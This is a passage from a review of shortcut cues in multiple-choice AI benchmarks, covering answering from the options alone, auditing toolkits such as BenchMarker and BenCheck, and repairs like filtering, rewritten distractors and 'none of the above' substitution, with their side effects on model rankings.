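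Chandak and colleagues ran into this problem with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that reads text but does not generate it. DeBERTa did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, where training on the endings alone gave 87%. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it did no better than always choosing the same letter. It learned nothing from these lists of ten options, although Qwen3-4B learned a lot from them.

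These properties make trained models useful for auditing a benchmark but less useful for finding out what an ordinary language model does on the test, since nobody normally trains it on the options first.

### A flaw in the test or a real ability?

Researchers disagree about what a high choices-only accuracy means. Chandak and colleagues argue that it exposes a basic weakness of multiple choice. A model has to tell a right answer from wrong ones, which is easier than producing one. If it can do this without the question, it may not be answering questions at all. They recommend having models answer in their own words.

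*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* argues that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw. A model that infers the question about recycling and answers it has used the knowledge being tested, and has done a harder task than the original. *BenchMarker* defines shortcuts in line with this view. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by majority vote, choose the right answer from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one.

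On TruthfulQA, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts once the matching guesses were excluded. Under the same definition, 31% of HellaSwag items and 12% of MMLU items still count as having shortcuts.

The 6% figure probably underestimates how many TruthfulQA questions contain a usable cue. The definition doesn't count an item if the models also guess its question, even when the item has an obvious odd one out that a weaker model could exploit. A model may also have chosen its answer first and made up the question afterwards. The definition relies on a language model to judge whether two questions match, and the best judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

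DeBERTa's results suggest that such cues are common. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on the newer, two-option version of TruthfulQA, although a small model of this kind seems unlikely to infer the hidden question and reason its way to an answer. The two groups' results are compatible because large models can often reconstruct the question, and many of the same items may also contain patterns that make this unnecessary.

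Whether inferring the question is a problem depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The 2025 study used ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, which all test knowledge or reasoning without a separate passage or picture. Its more favourable conclusion therefore does not apply to a benchmark like VCR.

Good distractors may even make the hidden question easier to infer. Designers choose wrong options that fit the question closely, so a model can work out a lot about the question from four options that all fit it. Unrelated distractors would hide the question better, but they would make the right answer much easier to spot when the model can see the question.

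### When the model can see the question

A model that can often answer correctly without seeing the question does not necessarily ignore the question when it is shown. Suppose a model scores 90% with the question and 50% without it. More than 40 of the 90 points may come from understanding the question, because the model may read every question carefully and fall back on the options only when it has nothing else, as a student would.

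Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, devised a better test. They searched 7,611 commonsense and science questions for pairs in which the right answer to each question meant the same as a wrong answer to the other, and gave both questions the same two options. In one pair the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is right for one of the questions. A model that ignores the question can do no better than chance, much as with WinoGrande's twin sentences.

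The search produced 820 questions, and 12 models ranked in nearly the same order on these as on the original benchmarks. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.88 when the models saw five solved examples and 0.91 when they saw ten, which means that only about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed places. If some models had owed their high ranking on the original benchmarks to cues in the options, they should have ranked lower on these questions.

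This is good evidence that no model reached a high rank mainly by reading the options. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because if all 12 models relied on the options equally, their scores would be inflated but their order would stay the same.

*BenchMarker* offers similar evidence. Ten models averaged 77% both on the items it classed as having shortcuts and on the rest, and removing the items with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. The 2025 study also examined traces from attempts in which the models could see the question. The models still used superficial cues, but usually as a final check after working out the answer.

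Weaker models and harder questions give more reason for concern. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, relied on the endings in HellaSwag, as described earlier. When answering SuperGPQA without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well with the question hidden as with it shown. They may have relied on the options because the questions were too hard to answer directly. When the models reasoned first, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably.

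Reasoning does not always keep a model from being distracted by the options. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes an experiment with HiToM, a set of stories that test whether a model can keep track of what one character thinks another believes. Reasoning models did substantially better when the options were removed, even though they could no longer guess among them or eliminate any. With the options in view, they often stopped working through the story step by step and looked for ways to justify one option or another. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

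## Auditing a benchmark for shortcuts before it is used

Researchers found most of the known shortcuts in benchmarks already in wide use. A designer can look for them before release, while the questions are still easy to change. The main methods are to train a model on the test itself, have language models inspect each question, and compute simple statistics over the whole dataset.

### Training a model on the test set

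The usual check on a benchmark with pictures is a blind run, in which an ordinary model answers the questions without the pictures. This finds questions a model can answer from general knowledge, but it misses many patterns specific to the benchmark, as does the prompting described in the previous section.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, train a model on the benchmark itself to find them. Their test-set stress test has five steps:

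1. Remove the images or videos and keep the text of the questions and options.
2. Split the questions at random into equal groups, called folds, usually five.
3. Fine-tune a language model on the questions and right answers in four of the folds.
4. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold, which it has not trained on.
5. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different held-out fold, until every question has an answer.

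The accuracy over all five folds estimates how much of the benchmark a model could answer without the pictures. Each question x also gets a bias score, s(x), which for a multiple-choice question is the probability the model gave to the right option. If s(x) is 0.9, the model was nearly certain of the answer without seeing the picture or having trained on that question.

Training on the test set is acceptable here, though it normally counts as cheating, because the designers discard the model and keep only the scores. If they trained it on similar questions from elsewhere, they might miss accidental patterns in this test, such as those caused by the choice of scenes.

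VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, has several such accidental patterns. Some questions ask in what order four objects appear. A clock is part of the right answer to 50 of these, and it always comes fourth. In CV-Bench, which uses still images, "keyboard" and "clothes" are the right answer whenever they are options in a question about depth. A model would not know these patterns from general knowledge, but it might learn them from a few hundred training questions.

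The table shows how much training raised the blind score of Qwen2-7B, a small language model:

| Benchmark | Subject | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Space and size in indoor videos | +17.9 points |
| CV-Bench | Counting, position and depth in images | +13.1 points |
| VideoMME | General questions about videos | +4.1 points |
| MMMU | College exam questions with images | −0.7 points |

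On VSI-Bench, the blind score rose from about 25% to 43%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 34%, so learning which answers are common could account for roughly half of the gain, and the rest must come from finer patterns.

GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from general knowledge, so MMMU's result does not mean that its questions require images. A blind run is enough to reveal this. Designers therefore need both the blind score before training and the gain from training.

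Models can also pick up these patterns in ordinary training. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench's but from other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the videos and from 25.9% to 44.7% without them. Nearly all of the improvement was available without the videos, so it would be misleading to report only the first pair of scores as evidence that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

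A faster version of the stress test replaces the language model with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that use features the designers choose by hand. The designers can then see which features the forest relies on. On VSI-Bench's questions about the size of objects, which give partial credit for close answers, the forest scored 61.4%, while always giving the most common answer scored 29.9%. The forest relied almost entirely on the typical size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model hardly needs the video to estimate the size of one.

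If an untrained model loses points for answering in the wrong format, some of the gain from training comes from learning the format. Qwen2 often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter. The researchers gave these answers the credit expected from a random guess. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points.

Training on some questions about a scene can also help a model answer others about the same scene. When the researchers kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The language model's gain barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

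A designer may also accidentally compute a hand-made feature from the held-out question's own answer. To check for this, the designer can shuffle the answers in the held-out fold and recompute the features, none of which should change.

Bias scores for single questions are less reliable than the totals. The language-model version flagged 200 questions in VSI-Bench as suspicious, and only 68 of them were among the forest's 1,000. Chance would produce an overlap of about 39. The two versions ranked questions by slightly different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. But even replacing Qwen2 with LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the 1,000 top-ranked questions. A designer should read a flagged question before deciding it is faulty.

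### Having language models inspect each question

BenchMarker, a toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, examines benchmark items one at a time. Its shortcut check flags an item if at least two of three models can pick the right answer from the options without inferring the real question.

The toolkit also checks for contamination, which means that an item is already online, where a model may have trained on it. It searches Google for the question together with its right answer, and GPT-5 then judges whether any page in the results contains the item exactly or almost exactly. A page that only states the relevant fact does not count.

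The remaining check uses 19 rules for writing exam questions, taken from a 2006 study of nursing exams. For each rule, a language model receives a definition and six examples and decides whether the item breaks the rule.

| What the rules cover | Rules |
|---|---|
| The question | Pose one focused problem; state it fully before the options; use clear language; leave out unnecessary text; avoid negatives such as "except"; avoid blanks and incomplete sentences |
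| The list of options | Have exactly one best answer; make distractors plausible; put numbers in ascending order; avoid combinations such as "A and B only"; avoid "all of the above"; avoid "none of the above" |
| Giveaways | Keep options similar in length; make their grammar fit the question; do not repeat the question's words in the right answer; avoid logical cues; avoid convergence cues; avoid absolute terms; avoid vague terms such as "often" |

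The question "Who has blood and parents?" contains a logical cue, because "person" is the only option that could be a "who". The other options include "vein" and "hospital". A convergence cue occurs when the right answer combines elements of the distractors. In one item, the right answer, "a plethora of snow", shares its large quantity with the distractor "an abundance of fire" and its subject with another distractor, "absolutely zero snow outside".

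Some of the rules don't suit AI benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether models can complete a passage, so it breaks the rule against incomplete sentences by design.

To test how reliable the automatic judgments were, Balepur and colleagues compared them with 8,042 human judgments. Of these, 229 were about contamination, 271 about shortcuts, 3,419 about whether benchmark questions followed the writing rules, and 4,123 about whether student exam questions did. The exam labels came from an earlier study. One researcher labelled all the other items and a second relabelled a sample, and they agreed more than 80% of the time on each check.

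The contamination check agreed with people 71% of the time. It was right about 86% of the items it flagged, so most of its errors were contaminated items it missed. Many of these misses occurred because Google's search API returns fewer pages than its public site.

On the writing rules, the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people on 82% of the benchmark items, but a judge that never found a fault would have agreed on 74%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 on the benchmark items and only 0.33 on the student exams. The writing scores are therefore reliable enough for comparing whole benchmarks, but not for removing single questions without reading them.

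The team then audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. The toolkit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online and 45% of MMLU's, but almost none of HellaSwag's, although that benchmark has been public since 2019. Even if a web search finds no page displaying a question, a model could still have trained on the benchmark's downloadable data files.

In seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of items broke at least two writing rules. Items taken from student exams broke fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or programs, but they appeared online more often, for example on flashcard and tutoring sites.

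Balepur and colleagues conclude that contamination tends to raise scores, but the evidence is mixed. Ten models averaged 85% on MMLU items that were online and 75% on the others, but they did worse on the online items in eight of the 12 benchmarks.

The effect of writing errors was more consistent. The same models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. Removing the faulty items also changed the models' ranking more than removing random ones did. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. But the top four models were within three points of one another on the remaining items. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also judged the items on seven of the 19 rules, so the selection may have favoured questions that it found clear.

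Models did worse on the items flagged for shortcuts in 11 of the 12 benchmarks, although one would expect a shortcut to make an item easier. On TruthfulQA, models averaged 60% on flagged items and 78% on the others. One possible reason is that the definition selects items whose questions are hard to guess from their options, and some of those questions may just be odd.

### Counting lengths, words and unchanged answers

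Statistical checks need no judgment about what a question means. BenCheck, a software package by Chizhov and colleagues, combines several of them. It compares the lengths of right and wrong options, counts how often the right answer is in each position, and uses a language model to look for grammatical errors. It also reruns a model with the question removed, and again with the right answer replaced by "none of the above".

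Option length can affect which questions a model gets right even when it doesn't give away the answers. In HellaSwag, the right answer is the longest option 23% of the time, so always choosing the longest would do no better than guessing. But the options in an item often differ greatly in length, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right answer was the longest and 59% when it was not.

For the check that removes the question, the package reports how many of the model's answers stay the same. The HellaSwag audit showed that this number means little without accounting for how often the model is right in both runs. The last column below gives the share of answers expected to stay the same if success in one run were independent of success in the other. PIQA asks which of two methods achieves an everyday physical goal, and Global PIQA is a newer, manually corrected set of similar questions. The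 model is Gemma 3 12B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with question | Accuracy without | Unchanged answers | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 58.8% | 54% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.6% | 50% |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 70% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 84.6% | 79.7% | 77.0% | 71% |

WinoGrande's figures are what blind guessing would produce. On PIQA, the model gets 77% right without being given the goal, and its answers with and without the goal match more often than expected, so it probably chooses partly from the methods alone even when it is given the goal. Global PIQA's English set has only 100 questions, too few to tell whether it is better.

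The result also depends on how the auditor hides the question. Replacing it with meaningless Latin text lowered Gemma's accuracy to 52.3% on HellaSwag and 71.4% on PIQA, well below its scores with the question removed. The filler probably distracts the model, so an auditor who used only this version would underestimate how well the model can answer from the options alone.

The "none of the above" check is meant to find faults in the answers marked as right. If a model first chose a distractor and then switches to "none of the above", the original right answer may not have been convincing. Across the four benchmarks, Gemma switched in 24% to 32% of the cases where it had first chosen a distractor. A switch is only a hint, since a model unsure of every option might do the same.

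A designer can also train a small classifier on simple features of the answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses six: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is. Without the questions, the classifier distinguished TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Negation helped most. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, probably because many questions are about popular misconceptions.

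BenchMarker flagged only 6% of TruthfulQA for shortcuts, so a designer who wants to remove stylistic cues needs this kind of test as well.

On PIQA, the same six features predicted the answer barely better than chance, although Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly from the options alone. Gemma must be using something other than length and negation, most likely knowledge of which methods make physical sense.

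BenCheck does not compare the options with the question, so a designer has to add a check that counts how often the right answer is the option sharing the most words with the question.

### Patterns that need both parts

VCR passes the answers-only test with BERT, but counting shared words gives the right answer about two thirds of the time. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, explain how this can happen with an extreme example. They added a code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair. The premise received A, C or E and the hypothesis received B, D or F, and the combination gave away the label:

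| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone doesn't help a model predict the label. Given both code words, a model can look up the label without using the meaning of either sentence.

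The researchers found a milder version in the real SNLI data. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. The gain equals 15% of the items the first model missed. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The noun alone does not contradict the hypothesis, but in the training captions, children near cameras are usually smiling. Using this association is not the inference that SNLI is meant to test, though one could call it knowledge of the world.

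An auditor can look for such patterns in the same way, by giving the model a small piece of the missing part that should not be enough to answer the question. The auditor still has to guess which piece to try. The stress test has the same limitation, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Because it removes the pictures, it cannot detect distractors that mention objects not shown in them.

### Whether models use the shortcut

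A high score on partial input shows that a shortcut exists. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in inference datasets, also treats such a score as a sign that models learn to exploit the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that assumption in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

Researchers chose SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone or from short word sequences. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which was set in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep the old label and be wrong.

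RoBERTa, trained on the original data with both sentences, gave the new label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% of the time for changes from neutral to entailment. It averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items and 91% on the ordinary test. It evidently used the premise most of the time. The drop may come partly from reliance on the old cues and partly from the edited items being harder.

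Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input results are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they are a reason to test the model but don't predict what the test will find. Their own findings come from one model and two related datasets.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. The program replaces the premise with one from a random other item, which nearly always makes the pair unrelated. It then counts how often a model changes its earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. Reliance on partial input varied with the dataset and task. GPT-3 changed its predictions less often after the swaps when its prompt contained more solved examples, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test improved.

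Swapping in a random premise is an easier test than carefully rewriting the original, because a model only has to detect that the two sentences are about different things. A good result therefore shows that the model uses the premise, but it is only weak evidence of how well the model understands it.

Both methods change the facts of the item. Changing only the cue tests for a particular shortcut more directly, as Ye and Kovashka partly did when they swapped tags and pronouns in VCR. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this test to models that look for the error in a record of another AI system's work. It moves one cue within the record but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

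## Repairing the wrong answers, and what repairs break

A designer who finds a shortcut can delete the questions that contain it, rewrite their wrong answers, or change how models respond. These repairs usually weaken the shortcut they target, but many leave other shortcuts in place or introduce new faults.

### Deleting the questions a model solves blind

The simplest repair is to show a model the options without the question and delete the items it still gets right. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether other models could still answer the remaining items from the options alone.

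The test used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. One is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "various everyday transactions". Only the first phrase comes from the Civil Code, so someone who knows the code can reject the distractor without seeing the question.

Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for each question, eight times in random orders, and deleted the question if the model picked the right answer at least five times. This left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing.

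Some other models scored far higher on the same questions. Their scores need one correction, because the right answer is A in 29.0% of the kept questions and many models favour certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, which earns it 0.92 × 29.0% = 26.7% before counting the other letters. The table compares each model's score with what its letter habits alone would earn:

| Model | Accuracy on options alone | Expected from letter habits | Excess, in points |
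|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Ovcharov tested 18 models that were not used in the filtering. Four scored far above what their preferences for certain answer letters would produce, and the other 14 scored at most 3.1 points above that level.

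The exam has been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorised it. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but when shown only the options, neither did better on those questions. This is evidence against memorisation for these two models. The check did not include GPT-5.6.

The filter did remove cues that many models share. On a sample of the deleted questions, 11 of the first 12 other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% from the options alone. The strongest models presumably have more legal knowledge than Haiku and can recognise true legal statements that Haiku can't. If so, a filter built with one model will always miss some questions that a model with more knowledge can answer from the options alone.

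Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain. Eltahir and colleagues used three models, all from Google, to remove the half of QuALITY's questions that could be answered without the passage. Qwen3-8B, a weaker model not used in the filter, still scored 33% on the remaining questions without seeing the passage. That is the score expected from solving 11% of them and guessing on the others.

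### How filters distort rankings

AFLite and similar filters go further and remove questions that a model answers easily when given the full input. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A model can score higher on such a test by making different mistakes from the model used for filtering, even if it makes just as many overall.

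Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly but miss different ones. If a filter keeps only the ten questions the first model missed, that model will score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally good. The filter may also remove every question that tests a skill the first model has, so a new model that lacks the skill won't lose any points for lacking it.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 models and four datasets. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions and ran it using each model's embeddings in turn. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on every filtered set.

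Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly all the models. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. On MultiNLI and SNLI, the strongest filters left the scores so close that a few questions could change a model's rank.

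Models did especially badly on sets filtered with their own base model. Nearly all of them ranked several places lower than on the full test, and none ranked higher. Adversarial NLI, where people wrote questions to fool a particular model, had a similar result. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance in those rounds, while most other models scored near chance.

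Ovcharov's filter may also penalise models that resemble Haiku. The more often a model picked the same options as Haiku, the larger the gap between its scores on the deleted and kept questions. The correlation was 0.89 across 12 models, but only 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers hardly depended on the content of the options.

### Why wrong keys survive

Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly can also raise the share of faulty questions in a test. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 50 have the wrong answer marked as right. A model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and picks the true answer to all 50 faulty ones, which count as mistakes under the answer key. A filter that deletes every question where the model's answer matches the key will keep 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 34% of the filtered test is faulty. If the filter uses a stronger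 model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, only 19 of those remain and the faulty share rises to 72%.

Phang and colleagues found signs of this in SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labelled each test item. When the filter used a stronger model, the labellers had agreed less about the items that remained. Low agreement can mean that an item is mislabelled, ambiguous or simply difficult, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. They expect that filtering with several models might be fairer to individual models, but would require many more resources and leave this problem unsolved.

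A filter that hides the question from the model may be less prone to this error, since it doesn't delete a question just because a model can answer it with the question visible. Given the full questions from the Ukrainian exam, GPT-5.6 matched the official key on 95.8% of a sample of kept questions and 96.0% of a sample of deleted ones, which gives no sign that the filter made wrong keys more common among the questions it kept.

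Bowman and Dahl would rather have designers check labels more carefully and build larger or harder tests. Tests need more questions as models improve. A test with a few thousand questions can usually detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% requires about a hundred times as many.

### Correcting for difficulty

A filtered test can still estimate performance on the original one if its designers know how difficult each question is. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, group the items by difficulty and use

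R = Σ p(h) × R(h),

where R(h) is a model's accuracy on items of difficulty h and p(h) is the share of such items in the test. Suppose a model scores 90% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. Its total is 80% on a test with four easy questions for every hard one, and 65% on a filtered test with equal numbers. Applying the original shares to the filtered results gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% again.

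This correction works only if the hard questions in the new test are a random sample of the hard questions in the old one. A filter that keeps whatever questions one model fails doesn't choose them at random, so the correction can't undo the bias against that model. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the correction on three image datasets, scoring each picture's difficulty by how often earlier models had failed on it.

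### Rewriting VCR's distractors

Deleting flawed questions shrinks a test, but better distractors can in principle save those questions. Wang and colleagues added a picture-matching score to VCR's formula for choosing distractors, but found that the distractors it selected still needed work. They had people improve more than 100 examples, then gave ChatGPT five of these as a guide and had it refine the rest.

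They also built two new tests. VCR-Fair is the selection of about 2,700 harder VCR questions described earlier. VCR-Adv has about 11,000 items made from those questions, with new answers and edited pictures.

| | VCR | VCR-Fair | VCR-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer shares the most words with the question | 66.3% | 48.7% | 43.9% |
| A distractor shares more words than the right answer | 29.2% | 32.1% | 41.1% |
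| Average similarity, right answer to distractors | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Average similarity, distractors to one another | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy of VL-BERT | 75.5% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

In VCR-Adv, the right answer no longer stands out from the wrong ones by this measure of similarity. The word-overlap cue is weaker but still there. The right answer has the most word overlap in 43.9% of items, compared with the roughly 21% expected, allowing for ties, if overlap were unrelated to correctness.

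Much of the improvement came from selecting questions rather than rewriting answers. Selecting questions for VCR-Fair cut the share of items in which the right answer leads by almost 18 points, and VCR-Adv cut it by only 5 more. The new distractors did more to raise the number of words that wrong answers share with the question. The comparison also can't separate the effect of picture matching from the effects of ChatGPT's edits or the changed pictures.

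The researchers hired crowd workers to verify every new item, and they name the cost and subjectivity of this checking as limitations.

### Borrowing true statements

Ovcharov tried a repair close to Adversarial Matching on 197 of the Ukrainian questions. It replaced the distractors with right answers of similar type and length, taken from other questions in the same area of law. All four options then stated real law, so a model could no longer reject a distractor for being legally false.

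Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the options alone fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, below chance, while its accuracy with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. The program had picked the new distractors for similarity to the question, so they resembled one another and the right answer stood out. Choosing distractors for similarity to the right answer reversed the pattern without removing it.

The repair removed most of Sonnet's advantage, although a model trained on the new options might learn to pick the odd one out. Ovcharov considers a score of 16.8% as exploitable as one of 38.6%, since someone could avoid the model's choice. With four options, however, guessing among the other three would score only (1 − 0.168)/3 = 27.7%.

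### Letting a language model write more options

MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, compared with four in MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors. Balepur and colleagues tested ten models, which averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that drop comes from the harder questions that MMLU-Pro also added.

The BenchMarker toolkit flagged more faults in the new version. The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key marks "zero" as right, but one of the distractors, "does not change", means the same thing, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

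The larger number of distractors could explain the whole increase, so these figures do not show that GPT-4 Turbo writes worse distractors than people do. If 10% of questions with three distractors have one that is also correct, and every distractor is equally likely to be faulty, then 27% of questions with nine distractors should have at least one. The same calculation gives 20% for implausible distractors. Both percentages are slightly above what BenchMarker found. Whatever the cause, about one question in five may have a second right answer.

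The extra options make a lucky guess less likely, but they also give models more to compare. As described earlier, a classifier trained on the options alone did better relative to chance on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on a copy of MMLU made by YourBench, a tool that has a language model write the questions and options. The classifier scored 61% on the copy, compared with 39% on the original MMLU.

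Distractors may be easiest to spot for the model that wrote them. On 113 Ukrainian items, Sonnet 4.6 scored 27.4% without seeing the questions when the distractors were the original ones, and 38.1% when it had written them itself. The sample is too small to establish the effect, but Ovcharov advises against testing models on distractors written by a model from the same family.

### Repairs that improve one measure and worsen another

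GoldenSwag is a filtered subset of HellaSwag made by the team that audited HellaSwag. According to BenchMarker, the share of questions with more than one right answer fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag. The share with large differences in option length also fell, from 52% to 43%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

Models also scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when prompted with the options alone, which suggested that GoldenSwag had fewer shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues then trained a classifier on the options, and it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The clean-up had evidently removed cues that models use without this training but left others that a classifier can learn.

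TruthfulQA's makers also released a new version after two researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on its four-option questions. Each question now has one right and one wrong answer, so there is no odd one out, but a trained classifier can still usually pick the right answer, as described earlier.

Asking a language model to fix badly written questions also has mixed results. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model TruthfulQA questions and the faults BenchMarker had found in them. The share of questions breaking at least two writing rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new fault in 56% to 68% of questions. BenchMarker's judgments of individual questions are unreliable, so some of these new faults may be false alarms.

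### Options that mean nothing without the question

The options in LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, offer almost no clues to the right answer. Each of its 1,655 four-option questions lists several numbered statements, and the options refer to them by number, as in "i and iii". Ovcharov found that GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when given only the options. When also given the question, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2%.

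This format still allows elimination. A model that can identify only statement i as false can reject every option that includes it, which may leave just one or two. BenchMarker's writing rules discourage similar options, such as "A and B only".

### Adding "none of the above"

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model can pick the least implausible option without determining whether it is right. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) makes this riskier by replacing one randomly chosen option in each question with "None of the above". If the replaced option was the right answer, "None of the above" becomes correct.

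Altering the questions in seven benchmarks lowered the average score of 18 open models from 70.8% to 58.5%. The drop varied enough between models to change their rankings. On the original questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7%, just behind the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at 76.8%. On the altered questions, Qwen scored 54.9% and Llama scored 67.0%.

Having models write out their reasoning before answering barely reduced the average loss. On the MMLU benchmarks, 14 models lost an average of 5.6 points when they answered directly and 5.2 when they reasoned first. Two models trained specifically for reasoning lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned first.

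The method fails on questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers. If the program removes the best answer, the next best becomes right, but the answer key lists "None of the above". Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions and left them unchanged. They made up about 20% of the questions in the MMLU benchmarks, and the classifier caught 98.9% of them. Elhady and colleagues put the share of faulty items at 1.1%, but the true figure should be far lower. The classifier would miss 1.1% of that 20%, and on a four-option test the program would remove the best answer from only a quarter of the missed questions, leaving about one faulty question in 2,000.

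Models can still exploit cues in the wording after this repair. If a test's wrong answers are clumsy and its right answers are fluent, a model can pick the fluent option when there is one and "None of the above" when there isn't. The lower scores may also partly reflect a tendency to avoid "None of the above", which some students also have.

### Pooling the options of several questions

Answer pooling also makes elimination harder, and it needs no new options. In this method, described in the first section, Eltahir and colleagues had models match several questions to one combined list of options.

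A model can use each option only once, so with N questions sharing M options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is (M − N)!/M!. For five questions and 20 options, this is 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about one in 1.9 million. For five separate four-option questions, it is one in 1,024.

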